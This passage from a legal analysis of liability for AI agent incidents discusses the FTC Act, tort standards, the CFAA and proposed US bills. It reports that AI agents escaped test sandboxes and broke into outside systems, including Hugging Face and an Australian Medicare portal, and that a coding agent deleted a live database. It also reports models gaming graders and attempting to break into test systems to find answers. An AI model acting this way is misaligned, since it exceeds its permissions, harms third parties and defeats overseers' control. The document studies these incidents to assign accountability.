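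The DoNotPay case suggests one way to hold a toolmaker responsible. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that "can stop" commands that would alter or destroy a live system. He also says that a member of Cursor's team had admitted, four months before the accident, to a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. If Cursor was still advertising protection it knew was unreliable, its position would resemble DoNotPay's, and Ferguson could pursue it without changing his mind about toolmakers. But Crane is an angry customer with a lawyer, so his account may be one-sided, and "can stop" is a weaker promise than "will stop". An investigator would need to know which protections PocketOS had switched on and whether they failed. The agent could have deleted the same database even if Cursor had advertised no protections, and Ferguson's record doesn't show whom he would have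 blamed in that case.

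## How the FTC Act would apply to an agent incident

Section 5 of the FTC Act does not mention hacking. To use it against a developer whose agent has broken into somebody's computers, the FTC has to show that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Hiding a break-in, the example Ferguson gave in Austin, is not a separate offence, so the FTC would have to show the same thing. It has charged late disclosure as deception in some cases and as unfairness in others.

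### Deception

The FTC (1983) set out the elements of deception in a letter to Congress that is still its basic guide. To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and must be material, meaning likely to affect what that consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually misled.

The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, on the theory that companies don't make claims their customers don't care about. It also presumes that claims significantly involving safety are material. If reasonable people could take a statement in two ways, the company is liable if either is false. It isn't liable for outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. An omission is deceptive only if it makes another statement, or a reasonable belief, misleading.

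To bring a deception case over the Hugging Face break-in, the FTC would need a public statement that OpenAI made before July and then contradicted through its conduct, because the break-in is not deceptive in itself. Suppose the company had promised business customers that it tested hacking skills only in sealed environments. That promise would have been false by July, because OpenAI's staff had watched agents get around their restrictions in May and June. The FTC could presume that the promise was material to buyers because it was express. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. The FTC also presumes that a claim is material when the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false, so evidence of such warnings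 would help its case.

The case would be much harder without an express promise. OpenAI could argue that people buy ChatGPT for what it does for them, and that the security of its test environments is not part of the product. The FTC would have to show that customers made assumptions about how the company runs its tests, which might require a survey. A vague statement about taking safety seriously wouldn't help the FTC much, because the agency generally doesn't pursue boasts that ordinary consumers discount.

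A warning may not protect a company either if customers are unlikely to see it. In its share prospectus, which Duball quotes, Anthropic warns that errors or misalignment in its autonomous products may have real-world consequences. Few people read a prospectus before they buy a subscription, and under the 1983 letter, accurate small print doesn't always correct a misleading headline.

A deception charge in the Medicare case would most likely rest on what OpenAI said afterwards. The FTC has accused SpyFone and SkyMed of misleading consumers through public statements about their own security breaches. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had no evidence of the agent reaching patient-level records. Nobody has shown that this was false, but if OpenAI had repeated it to the public knowing it was false, the FTC would have some basis for a charge.

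On 1 July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement that takes a broader view of deception by AI companies. Under it, a company may break the law by steering its system's answers towards undisclosed objectives, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The theory relies on what consumers reasonably expect of an AI system, which could in principle include how an agent behaves. But it concerns deliberate steering, so applying it to an aim that emerges by accident in training, like the grader-pleasing in the o3 experiment, would be a considerable stretch.

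### The White House promises

On 29 September, four days after Ferguson spoke, six companies made a public promise that the FTC may be able to use. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, "super intelligence" being his new term for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out, each company should have:

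1. internal controls on its models during training and deployment
2. an internal team to check that the controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing independently
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan nonetheless argues that the FTC can enforce the commitments, and he is probably right. As with an advertisement, the FTC doesn't need a contract to act. It only has to show that a promise was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. It has used this approach with voluntary codes before, notably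 against companies that falsely claimed to follow transatlantic privacy frameworks.

The signatories may not have promised much, though. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investments points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The negotiator calls such words unfalsifiable and notes that "will" appears only in a promise to hold regular meetings.

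But the accord's closing lines are firmer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories calling the controls critical and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". An FTC lawyer would start with that sentence. The accord also refers to building trust with customers, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. Both statements would help the FTC answer the objection that the promise was political and no customer relied on it.

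Suppose a signatory sells agents to businesses and repeats the commitments in its sales material. A year later it has no outside auditor, and its board committee has never met. A reasonable buyer would have taken the promise to mean that the company had an auditor and a working committee, and might have chosen another supplier if it had known otherwise. That meets the ordinary test for deception, and the 1983 letter lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices. The charge would be strongest if the company kept advertising the controls while knowing it didn't have them.

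A break-in by one of its agents would be harder for the FTC to use against the company. The controls are supposed to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". (Duball's text has "intended ways", evidently a slip.) A customer might read this as a guarantee, which a single break-in would make false. A customer might also read it as a description of what the controls are for, in which case a company with good controls would have kept its word even if an agent broke in somewhere. The FTC could argue that the company is liable for the first reading if that reading is reasonable. The second seems more natural, since few business customers expect any security system to be perfect.

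The accord can't make earlier conduct deceptive, and the Medicare, RubyGems and Hugging Face break-ins were all over before anyone signed it. It also covers only the six signatories, so Cursor, the maker of the agent product in the PocketOS accident, has promised nothing under it.

### Unfairness

A company can treat people unfairly without making any false statement. The FTC explained its test for unfairness in a 1980 letter signed by all five commissioners. The agency had earlier tried to ban advertising to children as immoral, which annoyed Congress so much that lawmakers withheld its funding and shut it down for several days. In 1994 Congress put the test into the statute. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

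Substantial injury usually means lost money, though an unwarranted risk to health or safety can be enough. Trivial and speculative harms don't count, and emotional distress ordinarily doesn't. A small harm to a large number of people may count, and so may a significant risk of concrete harm.

#### The hotel chain and the laboratory

The closest precedents are about companies that failed to keep hackers out. The best known is *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a hotel group whose network was hacked three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text, that the user name and password for one hotel's system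 were both "micros", the developer's name, and that Wyndham failed to check its network for the same malicious software after the first attack.

Wyndham argued that a business that is the victim of a crime can't be treating its customers unfairly. The judges could think of no legal authority for that. They held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if a criminal caused it more directly, and added that Wyndham could not plausibly call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. They were deciding only whether the FTC's allegations, if true, could amount to unfairness.

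In the July attack, Hugging Face was in Wyndham's position, since intruders entered its systems with the help of exposed credentials. Read narrowly, the precedent is more of a threat to Hugging Face than to OpenAI, but its reasoning still counts against OpenAI. If a hotel chain can be held responsible for the acts of criminals it had never met, a developer can hardly escape responsibility on the grounds that its own agent was the direct cause. The warnings of May and June were also OpenAI's equivalent of Wyndham's first attack.

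The FTC had less success in the other leading case, against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. LabMD's billing manager had the music-sharing program LimeWire on her computer and had set it to share her documents folder. For ten months, that folder held a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A data-security firm found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, when LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to get a copy. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency had not proved substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision, reasoning that the disclosure itself harmed privacy and that leaving such a file exposed was likely to cause worse harm.

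On appeal, Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, did not rule on injury and threw out the FTC's order as too vague to enforce. He also wrote that a practice is unfair only if it both injures consumers and offends a well-established policy in a statute, the Constitution or judge-made law. This goes further than the statute, which lets the FTC consider public policy as evidence but doesn't require it to. An agent case could probably still pass Tjoflat's test, because he was willing to assume that ordinary negligence would satisfy the policy requirement.

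His ruling came from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. A business that operates nationwide can usually choose which appeals court reviews an FTC order, so OpenAI could probably choose the Eleventh Circuit even though it is based in San Francisco, and its lawyers would have good reason to do so.

#### Is a hacked company a consumer?

The FTC's biggest difficulty in the Hugging Face case is finding an injured consumer. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but it is a company. The FTC's 1964 test for unfairness expressly included injury to "competitors or other businessmen", but the 1994 statute refers only to consumers.

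Businesses can still be consumers when they buy things. In October 2026 the FTC sued Toast, which sells payment systems to restaurants, over alleged hidden fees and unwanted subscriptions. A few days later it announced a settlement with Riverside Payments, which had allegedly deceived small businesses about the cost of processing card payments (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Blog Updates*, 2026). In both cases, though, the businesses allegedly harmed were the defendants' own customers. Hugging Face had bought nothing from OpenAI connected with the attack, and if anything OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer.

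The FTC would do better to look for people injured by the intrusion into Hugging Face, who would not need to be OpenAI's customers. In the LabMD case, the FTC treated the patients in the laboratory's file as injured consumers, even though the laboratory served their doctors. Hugging Face's users could also count as injured consumers if the intrusion had exposed their data, cost them money or put them at serious risk of either. The public accounts describe a deep intrusion but don't identify users who lost anything.

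Ferguson's FTC is unlikely to fill that gap with a case based only on risk. DiResta (2026), in *Where the FTC Stands on AI*, reads the agency's decision to set aside the Rytr order as a sign that it wants evidence of actual harm. The statute also allows cases over likely injury, so the agency's leaders chose this position and could change it. But they criticised an earlier Commission for punishing a developer without proof of injury, so it would be awkward for them to do the same.

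PocketOS would be an easier case on this point because the firm was a paying customer of Cursor, and the people who couldn't collect their cars were consumers by any definition. Railway recovered the data within days, so the FTC would have to show that the disruption that Saturday and the work of rebuilding bookings amounted to substantial injury across all the rental firms.

#### The Australian portal

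American law probably covers the intrusion into the Medicare portal, but the FTC would first have to show that it applies to a computer system in Australia. The U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* covers unfair and deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they cause reasonably foreseeable injury inside the United States or involve material conduct there. Decisions by a San Francisco company about how to run its agents should meet the second condition. The provision also allows restitution for victims abroad. It comes from a 2006 law that is due to expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress extends it again.

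OpenAI might still argue that an internal research exercise wasn't commerce. That argument is weak because the company sells the models it evaluates, and Section 5 also covers practices "affecting" commerce.

But the foreign-commerce provision only extends where the FTC can act. An unfairness case still requires substantial injury to consumers. Services Australia is a government agency that wasn't buying anything, and the portal held only aggregated figures. Unless investigators find that the agent reached records about individuals, an unfairness case about the Medicare breach would probably fail for lack of injury.

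#### Avoidance and benefits

The rest of the test is easier for the FTC to meet. Hugging Face users had no way to know about OpenAI's hacking test or opt out of it. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face should have guarded its credentials better, but the statute concerns what consumers could reasonably have avoided, and users don't control a platform's passwords. The 1980 letter also acknowledges that people could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything first, but it treats this as too expensive to expect of them.

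How much benefit the FTC would weigh depends on how it defines the practice. If the practice is testing whether AI models can hack, the benefits are considerable, because developers need the results to design safeguards. If it is continuing a test after agents have escaped their sandbox, the only benefit is whatever OpenAI gained by not stopping to repair it. The second description is fairer, since OpenAI could have run the same test later in a better sandbox.

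The FTC also has to weigh the wider burdens of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. The administration went further in its AI Action Plan and told the agency to review its existing investigations for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight. Requiring a company of OpenAI's size to fix a known hole before restarting a test would be a modest burden.

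A developer could also argue that the FTC has never explained what counts as safe testing of agents. Wyndham made a similar argument about cybersecurity and lost. The Third Circuit observed that a company lacks fair notice of a civil law about business conduct only if the law's standard is so vague as to be no standard at all.

### Late disclosure

No general federal statute requires companies to report breaches to the people affected. The authority that Ferguson mentioned in Austin comes from a few cases and a May 2022 blog post by FTC staff.

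In the post, the FTC's staff argued that Section 5 sometimes creates a "de facto breach disclosure requirement", because silence can leave people exposed to harm they might have prevented. They said a breached entity may violate Section 5 if it fails to tell people what they need to know to protect themselves, even if no breach-notification law applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Blog* (2022) interpreted this as a duty to disclose that could apply where state law imposes none.

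Other lawyers were scornful. Wyrick Robbins' *Abracadabra the FTC pulls a new federal breach notice standard* accused the agency of inventing a national standard and called the result "a fairly vague enforcement threat". The firm found only one FTC rule that required notice of a breach, and it covered health records. Since 2024, a second rule has required certain financial companies to report larger breaches to the agency. Neither rule would normally apply to an AI developer.

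The criticism of the post is fair, because staff can't create a legal duty by writing about one. The cases behind the post have more weight. Uber waited more than a year to tell people about a breach, and the FTC alleged that the delay helped make its promise of reasonable security deceptive. CafePress, an online shop for customised goods, also failed to notify customers promptly after breaches, and the FTC charged the delay as one of several unfair security practices. Both companies settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right.

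#### Somebody else's breach

The staff's phrase "a breached entity" fits Uber and CafePress, which each lost their own customers' data, but not a company whose agent has broken into someone else's system. In the Medicare incident, Services Australia was the breached entity and OpenAI was the intruder.

The reason for requiring a careless victim to disclose a breach applies at least as well to the party that caused it, so it would be odd if the law let that party stay silent. Services Australia hadn't noticed this breach, and the only people who knew about it worked for OpenAI. During the month that OpenAI kept quiet, the agency was running a portal with a weakness that anyone else could have used.

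The extension is still legally difficult. The Uber theory requires a promise that the company's silence made misleading, and OpenAI had apparently made no promises to Services Australia. The CafePress theory requires an injury to consumers that earlier notice would have prevented or reduced. The portal held only aggregated figures, so there may have been no such injury.

In the RubyGems case, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI's apparent failure to tell the service anything caused some harm. The agents had gone after users' credentials, but the people running RubyGems already knew they were under attack and could warn their users, and they found no evidence of a successful theft. OpenAI could have told them who was responsible and what its agents had tried, which might have helped them check. The delay in the Hugging Face case was too short to justify a lawsuit, because OpenAI disclosed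 its role a day after finding the platform's credentials among its agents' files.

The FTC's authority would apply more directly if an agent got into its own developer's systems and exposed customers' data there. The developer would be a breached company in the ordinary sense, and it wouldn't matter that the intruder was its own software. OpenAI's agents got further into the company's systems in July, but OpenAI has not reported any loss of customer data.

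### What the FTC could make a company do

When the FTC wins a case, the first result is usually an order requiring the company to stop the unlawful practice. The agency can seek that order from one of its own administrative judges, with appeals to the commissioners and then to a federal court, or it can ask a federal judge directly for an injunction. FTC orders commonly last twenty years.

In LabMD, the appeal court refused to enforce an FTC order telling the laboratory to adopt a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. It refused because the order contained no prohibitions and set what Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) summarises as "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Tjoflat suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have survived.

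An order that told OpenAI to keep its agents under reasonable control would have the same defect. The FTC could instead bar the company from running hacking tests on any machine that can reach the internet, or require it to notify the owner of an outside system within three days of discovering an intrusion. A judge could tell whether the company had obeyed either term. But precise terms go out of date quickly, and the agents in July got out through a store of software packages that few people would have thought to mention in an order.

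Money is harder to get because *AMG Capital* ended the FTC's usual way of obtaining refunds in federal court, except where a company has broken a specific rule. The agency can also sue for refunds after winning a final order in its own administrative process, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Careless testing of an agent would seldom meet that standard, though knowingly false claims about safety might.

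The agency often gets around this problem by adding claims under a second law. Its recent cases against Dollar General, Riverside Payments and the landlord Progress Residential all included claims under a financial-privacy statute, which lets it seek money in a way that Section 5 does not. In the Dollar General case, it argued that false prices had induced shoppers to hand over their payment details. A break-in by a research agent seems unlikely to fit that statute, but misleading sales of an agent subscription might.

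Civil penalties go to the government rather than to victims. The FTC can't normally get one for a first violation of Section 5, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What can you buy for $51,744* explains. The main possibilities are these:

| Situation | Refunds | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of Section 5, in federal court | No | No |
| First violation, in the FTC's own process | Only through a later lawsuit over dishonest or fraudulent conduct | No |
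| Violation of a specific FTC rule | Yes | Yes, if the company knew or should have known |
| Violation of an earlier FTC order against the same company | Possibly, as further relief from the court | Yes |
| Conduct the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against someone else | Not by this route | Yes, if the company knew the conduct was unlawful |

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Agencies usually raise such amounts for inflation each January, but they had no cost-of-living adjustment to apply for 2026, as the Federal Maritime Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026) when it kept its own penalties at 2025 levels. The FTC was still quoting $53,088 in late October.

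The size of the penalty depends largely on how a judge counts violations. If a company continues to disobey an order, each day is a separate offence, as Mondaq's *Show me the money* notes. The penalty for a hundred days would therefore be at most about $5.3 million, a very small sum for a leading AI developer. If a judge counted each misled customer instead, the total could be far higher. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order.

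No FTC rule deals with agents, so a developer facing its first case over a break-in would probably receive an order but no fine. It could face penalties if it later violated the order. Other developers could face penalties only if the FTC had won a contested case, because a settlement doesn't count as a ruling against anyone else. Most of the agency's data-security cases have ended in settlements, so the first company to settle over an agent might be the only one at risk of penalties.

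## Intent, negligence and strict liability

The FTC can win a Section 5 case without showing that a company meant to harm anyone, but a prosecutor who charges a company under the main federal hacking law has to prove intent. A company can therefore be responsible for its agent under one law and not the other on the same facts.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a hacking test against one program. The agent gets out of its sandbox and breaks into a stranger's server, which nobody had asked it to enter. Four standards of fault, from the easiest to prove to the hardest, lead to different results:

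| Standard | What the other side must prove | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | Liable, however careful it was |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken | Depends on the risk it should have seen and the cost of preventing it |
| Knowledge | It knew that the agent was breaking in, or was practically certain to | Liable only if staff saw the break-in happening or coming |
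| Intent | It wanted the agent to enter that system without permission | Not liable |

Recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, falls between negligence and knowledge. One of the bills in Congress uses this standard.

### Liability without fault

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs among them. Developers themselves say their models are getting better at hacking and safeguards are imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers will remain whatever they do. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the model's user could each owe a victim full damages, and OpenAI was both host and user in the July attack.

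Strict liability helps victims mostly by giving them less to prove. In a negligence case, a jury might have to work out from current research what a careful developer would have done, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents had attacked it and what the attack had cost.

Judges would have to stretch the doctrine that Porcaro calls ready-made. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law on civil wrongs, limits it to physical harm and excludes activities in common use. Copying a code repository doesn't physically harm anyone, and using an AI model is very common. Running a hacking test with the safeguards off is much rarer, so a judge could more easily extend the doctrine to that than to advanced AI in general.

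Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability was gaining support by October, but warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The open-source objection is serious because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't watch what people do with it or charge them for the risk, so it may stop publishing. AI companies might enter their customers' businesses, presumably because they would rather do the work themselves than pay for their customers' mistakes.

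Insurance might ease some of the burden of liability. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event on 13 October discussed borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law under which nuclear plants carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident.

Product liability can also apply without proof of carelessness, at least where a product leaves the factory with a fault. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, relied on this idea in the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. The act would class AI systems as products so that people they harm can sue. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, quotes him comparing AI systems to a defective toy car that injures a child. However, product liability generally covers companies that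 sell or distribute a product, as a toy company does, while most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model.

### What reasonable care costs

Negligence is the usual standard in American accident cases. Keith explains that a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. Hugging Face could have trouble showing such an injury, because many American courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as that.

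Lawyers often explain reasonable precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer can move its hacking tests to a network with no route to the internet. This costs $200,000 per test and would prevent every break-in. A break-in costs its victims $5 million on average. The developer doesn't know how likely one is. It puts a 95 per cent chance on the risk being low, at one test in 100, and a 5 per cent chance on its being high, at one test in five. Before any testing, then:

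P = (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.0195

Multiplied by $5 million, that comes to $97,500, which is less than the closed network costs, so the developer isn't negligent if it goes without one. If the first test ends in a break-in, the developer should consider the two possibilities about equally probable, because a break-in is 20 times more likely if the risk is high.

| Tests so far | Chance that the risk is high | P for the next test | P × L | Closed network required? |
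|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.0% | $97,500 | No |
| One, ending in a break-in | 51% | 10.7% | $537,000 | Yes |
| Two, both ending in break-ins | 95% | 19.1% | $957,000 | Yes |

After one break-in, the developer knows enough that choosing the cheaper set-up is negligent, even though the agents and the network have not changed. Even if the closed network stopped only half of all break-ins, it would prevent about $269,000 of expected loss in the second test, which is still more than it costs.

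Judges rarely have figures like these, and juries usually hear about reasonable care rather than an equation. The formula still shows whose losses count. L includes outsiders' losses, so a developer that considers only its own will spend too little on containment.

Real warnings are also less clear than a break-in during the previous test. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get round restrictions in May and June, which should have raised their estimate of P, though probably by less than a known break-in would have. Other companies' accidents matter too once they are public, because the legal standard is what a reasonable developer would have known. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, had all announced serious containment failures, as the Institute for Law & AI noted when it co-hosted an event about them (LawAI, 2026).

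The British case resembles OpenAI's. Porcaro describes a model that tried to break into the institute's own test systems to find the answers to an impossible task, and impossible tasks had also set off the cheating in ExploitGym. Checking beforehand that the tasks can be solved is fairly cheap, so a developer that skips this check after the summer of 2026 will have to account for a low burden of precaution (B) as well as a high probability of harm (P). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* already calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

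### Knowing that it might happen

Some lawyers think repeated incidents prove more than negligence. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told the news site CyberScoop that only the first company could say it hadn't known what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, another one is at a minimum "knowing" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

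Kajunju's argument is much better as a case for negligence. A delivery company with a thousand vans knows that some of them will crash this year, but it doesn't knowingly cause each crash. Criminal lawyers usually say a person knows a result will follow only if they are practically certain of it. In the invented example, the chance of a break-in during the third test was still only 19 per cent.

Knowledge would be easier to prove if staff had watched an agent enter an outside system and let it continue. OpenAI's staff did let a test continue after the 27 June alert, but that alert was about agents misusing the company's own package store. They traced the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over.

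California's computer-crime statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. A company that launches an agent has arguably caused whatever access follows, so the main dispute is whether it did so knowingly. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a non-profit group sued OpenAI under that law over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September.

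### Intending the break-in

Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, because societies mostly reserve punishment for people who did wrong deliberately (Mondaq, *Artificial Guilt?*). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, follows this pattern. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. According to the Senate report on the 1986 version, the access had to be the person's conscious objective.

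The Justice Department's policy adds that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson concludes that companies such as OpenAI would have a strong defence, because nobody there told an agent to hack a victim or even suggested it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute.

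The Act does set lower standards for damage. One offence covers intruders who recklessly damage a computer, and another covers intruders who cause damage and loss, whatever their state of mind about the damage. But both offences require intentional access without authorisation, so a developer that never intended the access hasn't committed either, however reckless it was about the consequences.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, traces the problem to an assumption in hacking law that a human intended the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the gap at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's summer would make it read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

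He is probably right, but replacing the agent with an employee supplies the intent that a prosecutor lacks. American prosecutors can generally charge a company with a crime that an employee committed on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. With an agent, they would have to find a person at OpenAI who wanted the break-in, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone did.

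Ferguson was speaking as a consumer-protection official, and his description of AI agents as tools doesn't carry over to criminal law. In a civil case, it helps connect what an agent did to the company that used it. In a hacking prosecution, it helps the defence, because a tool has no intentions and the people using this agent had meant it to attack something else.

One way around the gap is to make Ohm's swap a legal test and hold a company responsible whenever a human who did the same things would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" but prefers to give agents legal duties of their own, mainly because judges and jurors may struggle to imagine a human doing what an agent can do. The Hugging Face agents are fairly easy to compare with a human, since they reasoned in English and one of them wrote that the user hadn't authorised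 the attack. The comparison may be harder in later cases. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the same Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that humans couldn't fully understand.

*If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for a federal court to test the question now. It argues that executives would quickly install better controls if the alternative were prison. They might, but a prosecutor still has to prove the offence as Congress defined it, and speakers on the October panel warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent had done something unlawful.

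Albanese requested advice on possible offences as part of a wider review of Australia's response to AI-related cyber incidents. He said the review would consider law enforcement and new legislation, and that the incident would inform the government's planned law on AI standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He didn't name an offence in the remarks the magazine quotes. The most obvious candidate in Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data, would raise the same difficulty as the CFAA, because a person must have intended to cause the access and known it was unauthorised.

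But the Code lets Australian prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. The decision to keep testing after warnings would be relevant evidence if it applied to the Medicare case. The warnings in the public record concern other tests, though, and the alert of 27 June came about a week after the agent entered the portal. A prosecutor would therefore need to know much more about what OpenAI's staff had seen by then.

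### The Senate hearing

Ohm was one of five witnesses at the hearing, *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, which Hawley chaired. The others included the heads of METR and Apollo Research (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026)). Ohm's doubts were about laws that depend on proving human intent. He told the senators that the FTC Act and state tort law, which covers negligence and defective products, could hold AI companies accountable in civil courts, and he praised judge-made law for adapting to new situations (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

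LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that one of his proposals was to amend the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already lets some victims sue, but they have to prove a violation, which usually requires showing intent. The same provision bars suits over negligently designed software. A new right to sue would add little unless Congress relaxed those limits for agents.

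Ohm also asked for strict liability. Roll Call makes his proposal sound like a general rule for AI developers, but LaCasse reports that it was limited to serious physical injury or death, and Liu's account also includes damage to critical infrastructure. The narrower accounts are more detailed and probably closer to what he meant. On that reading, his rule wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and hit a platform that few people would call critical infrastructure. Negligence would still be the main standard for the kind of break-in that prompted the hearing.

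Hawley wanted companies to pay, but he described two different standards. He said, "If you break it, you pay for it," which is strict liability. He also said that the makers should be responsible if they had made a product "in a reckless kind of way" and it caused significant harm. A company that took every sensible precaution would have to pay only under the first standard.

His fellow Republicans mostly focused on other issues, with Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressing competition with China. Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Other Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Richard Blumenthal dismissed the previous day's "morally binding" White House accord as unenforceable. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability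 and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### Old law or new

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, agrees with him that existing law applies to AI companies. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reported in September that she was calling on the government to enforce that law against them. She and Ferguson disagree about how early the FTC should step in. Khan's Commission brought the Rytr case over Ferguson's dissent. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that in January 2025 Ferguson also objected that a staff report on AI partnerships "speculated" about possible effects on competition.

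That disagreement matters less after an actual break-in, since Ferguson usually objects that nobody has shown any harm. It still matters because the FTC would need injured consumers, and Khan might be more willing than Ferguson to bring a case based on a risk of injury.

Ohm's position is compatible with much of what Ferguson and Khan say. He accepts that existing law may cover the OpenAI incident, but he told Tech Policy Press that the result would be "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better. Arnold (2023) made a similar argument to senators, warning that courts could respond slowly because they are limited to the cases in front of them. In the meantime, the wrong parties might pay and some victims might get nothing. These are good reasons to clarify civil law by statute, even if Ferguson and Khan are right. The case for changing the CFAA is stronger because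 its wording excludes most of these incidents.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill in October that tries to do this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* has a misleading headline, because the AI Agent Accountability Act would hold companies and people liable, not agents. It has two main rules:

- Anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss would come under the CFAA. Knowing that the agent was running would replace intending the break-in.
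- A developer would be liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

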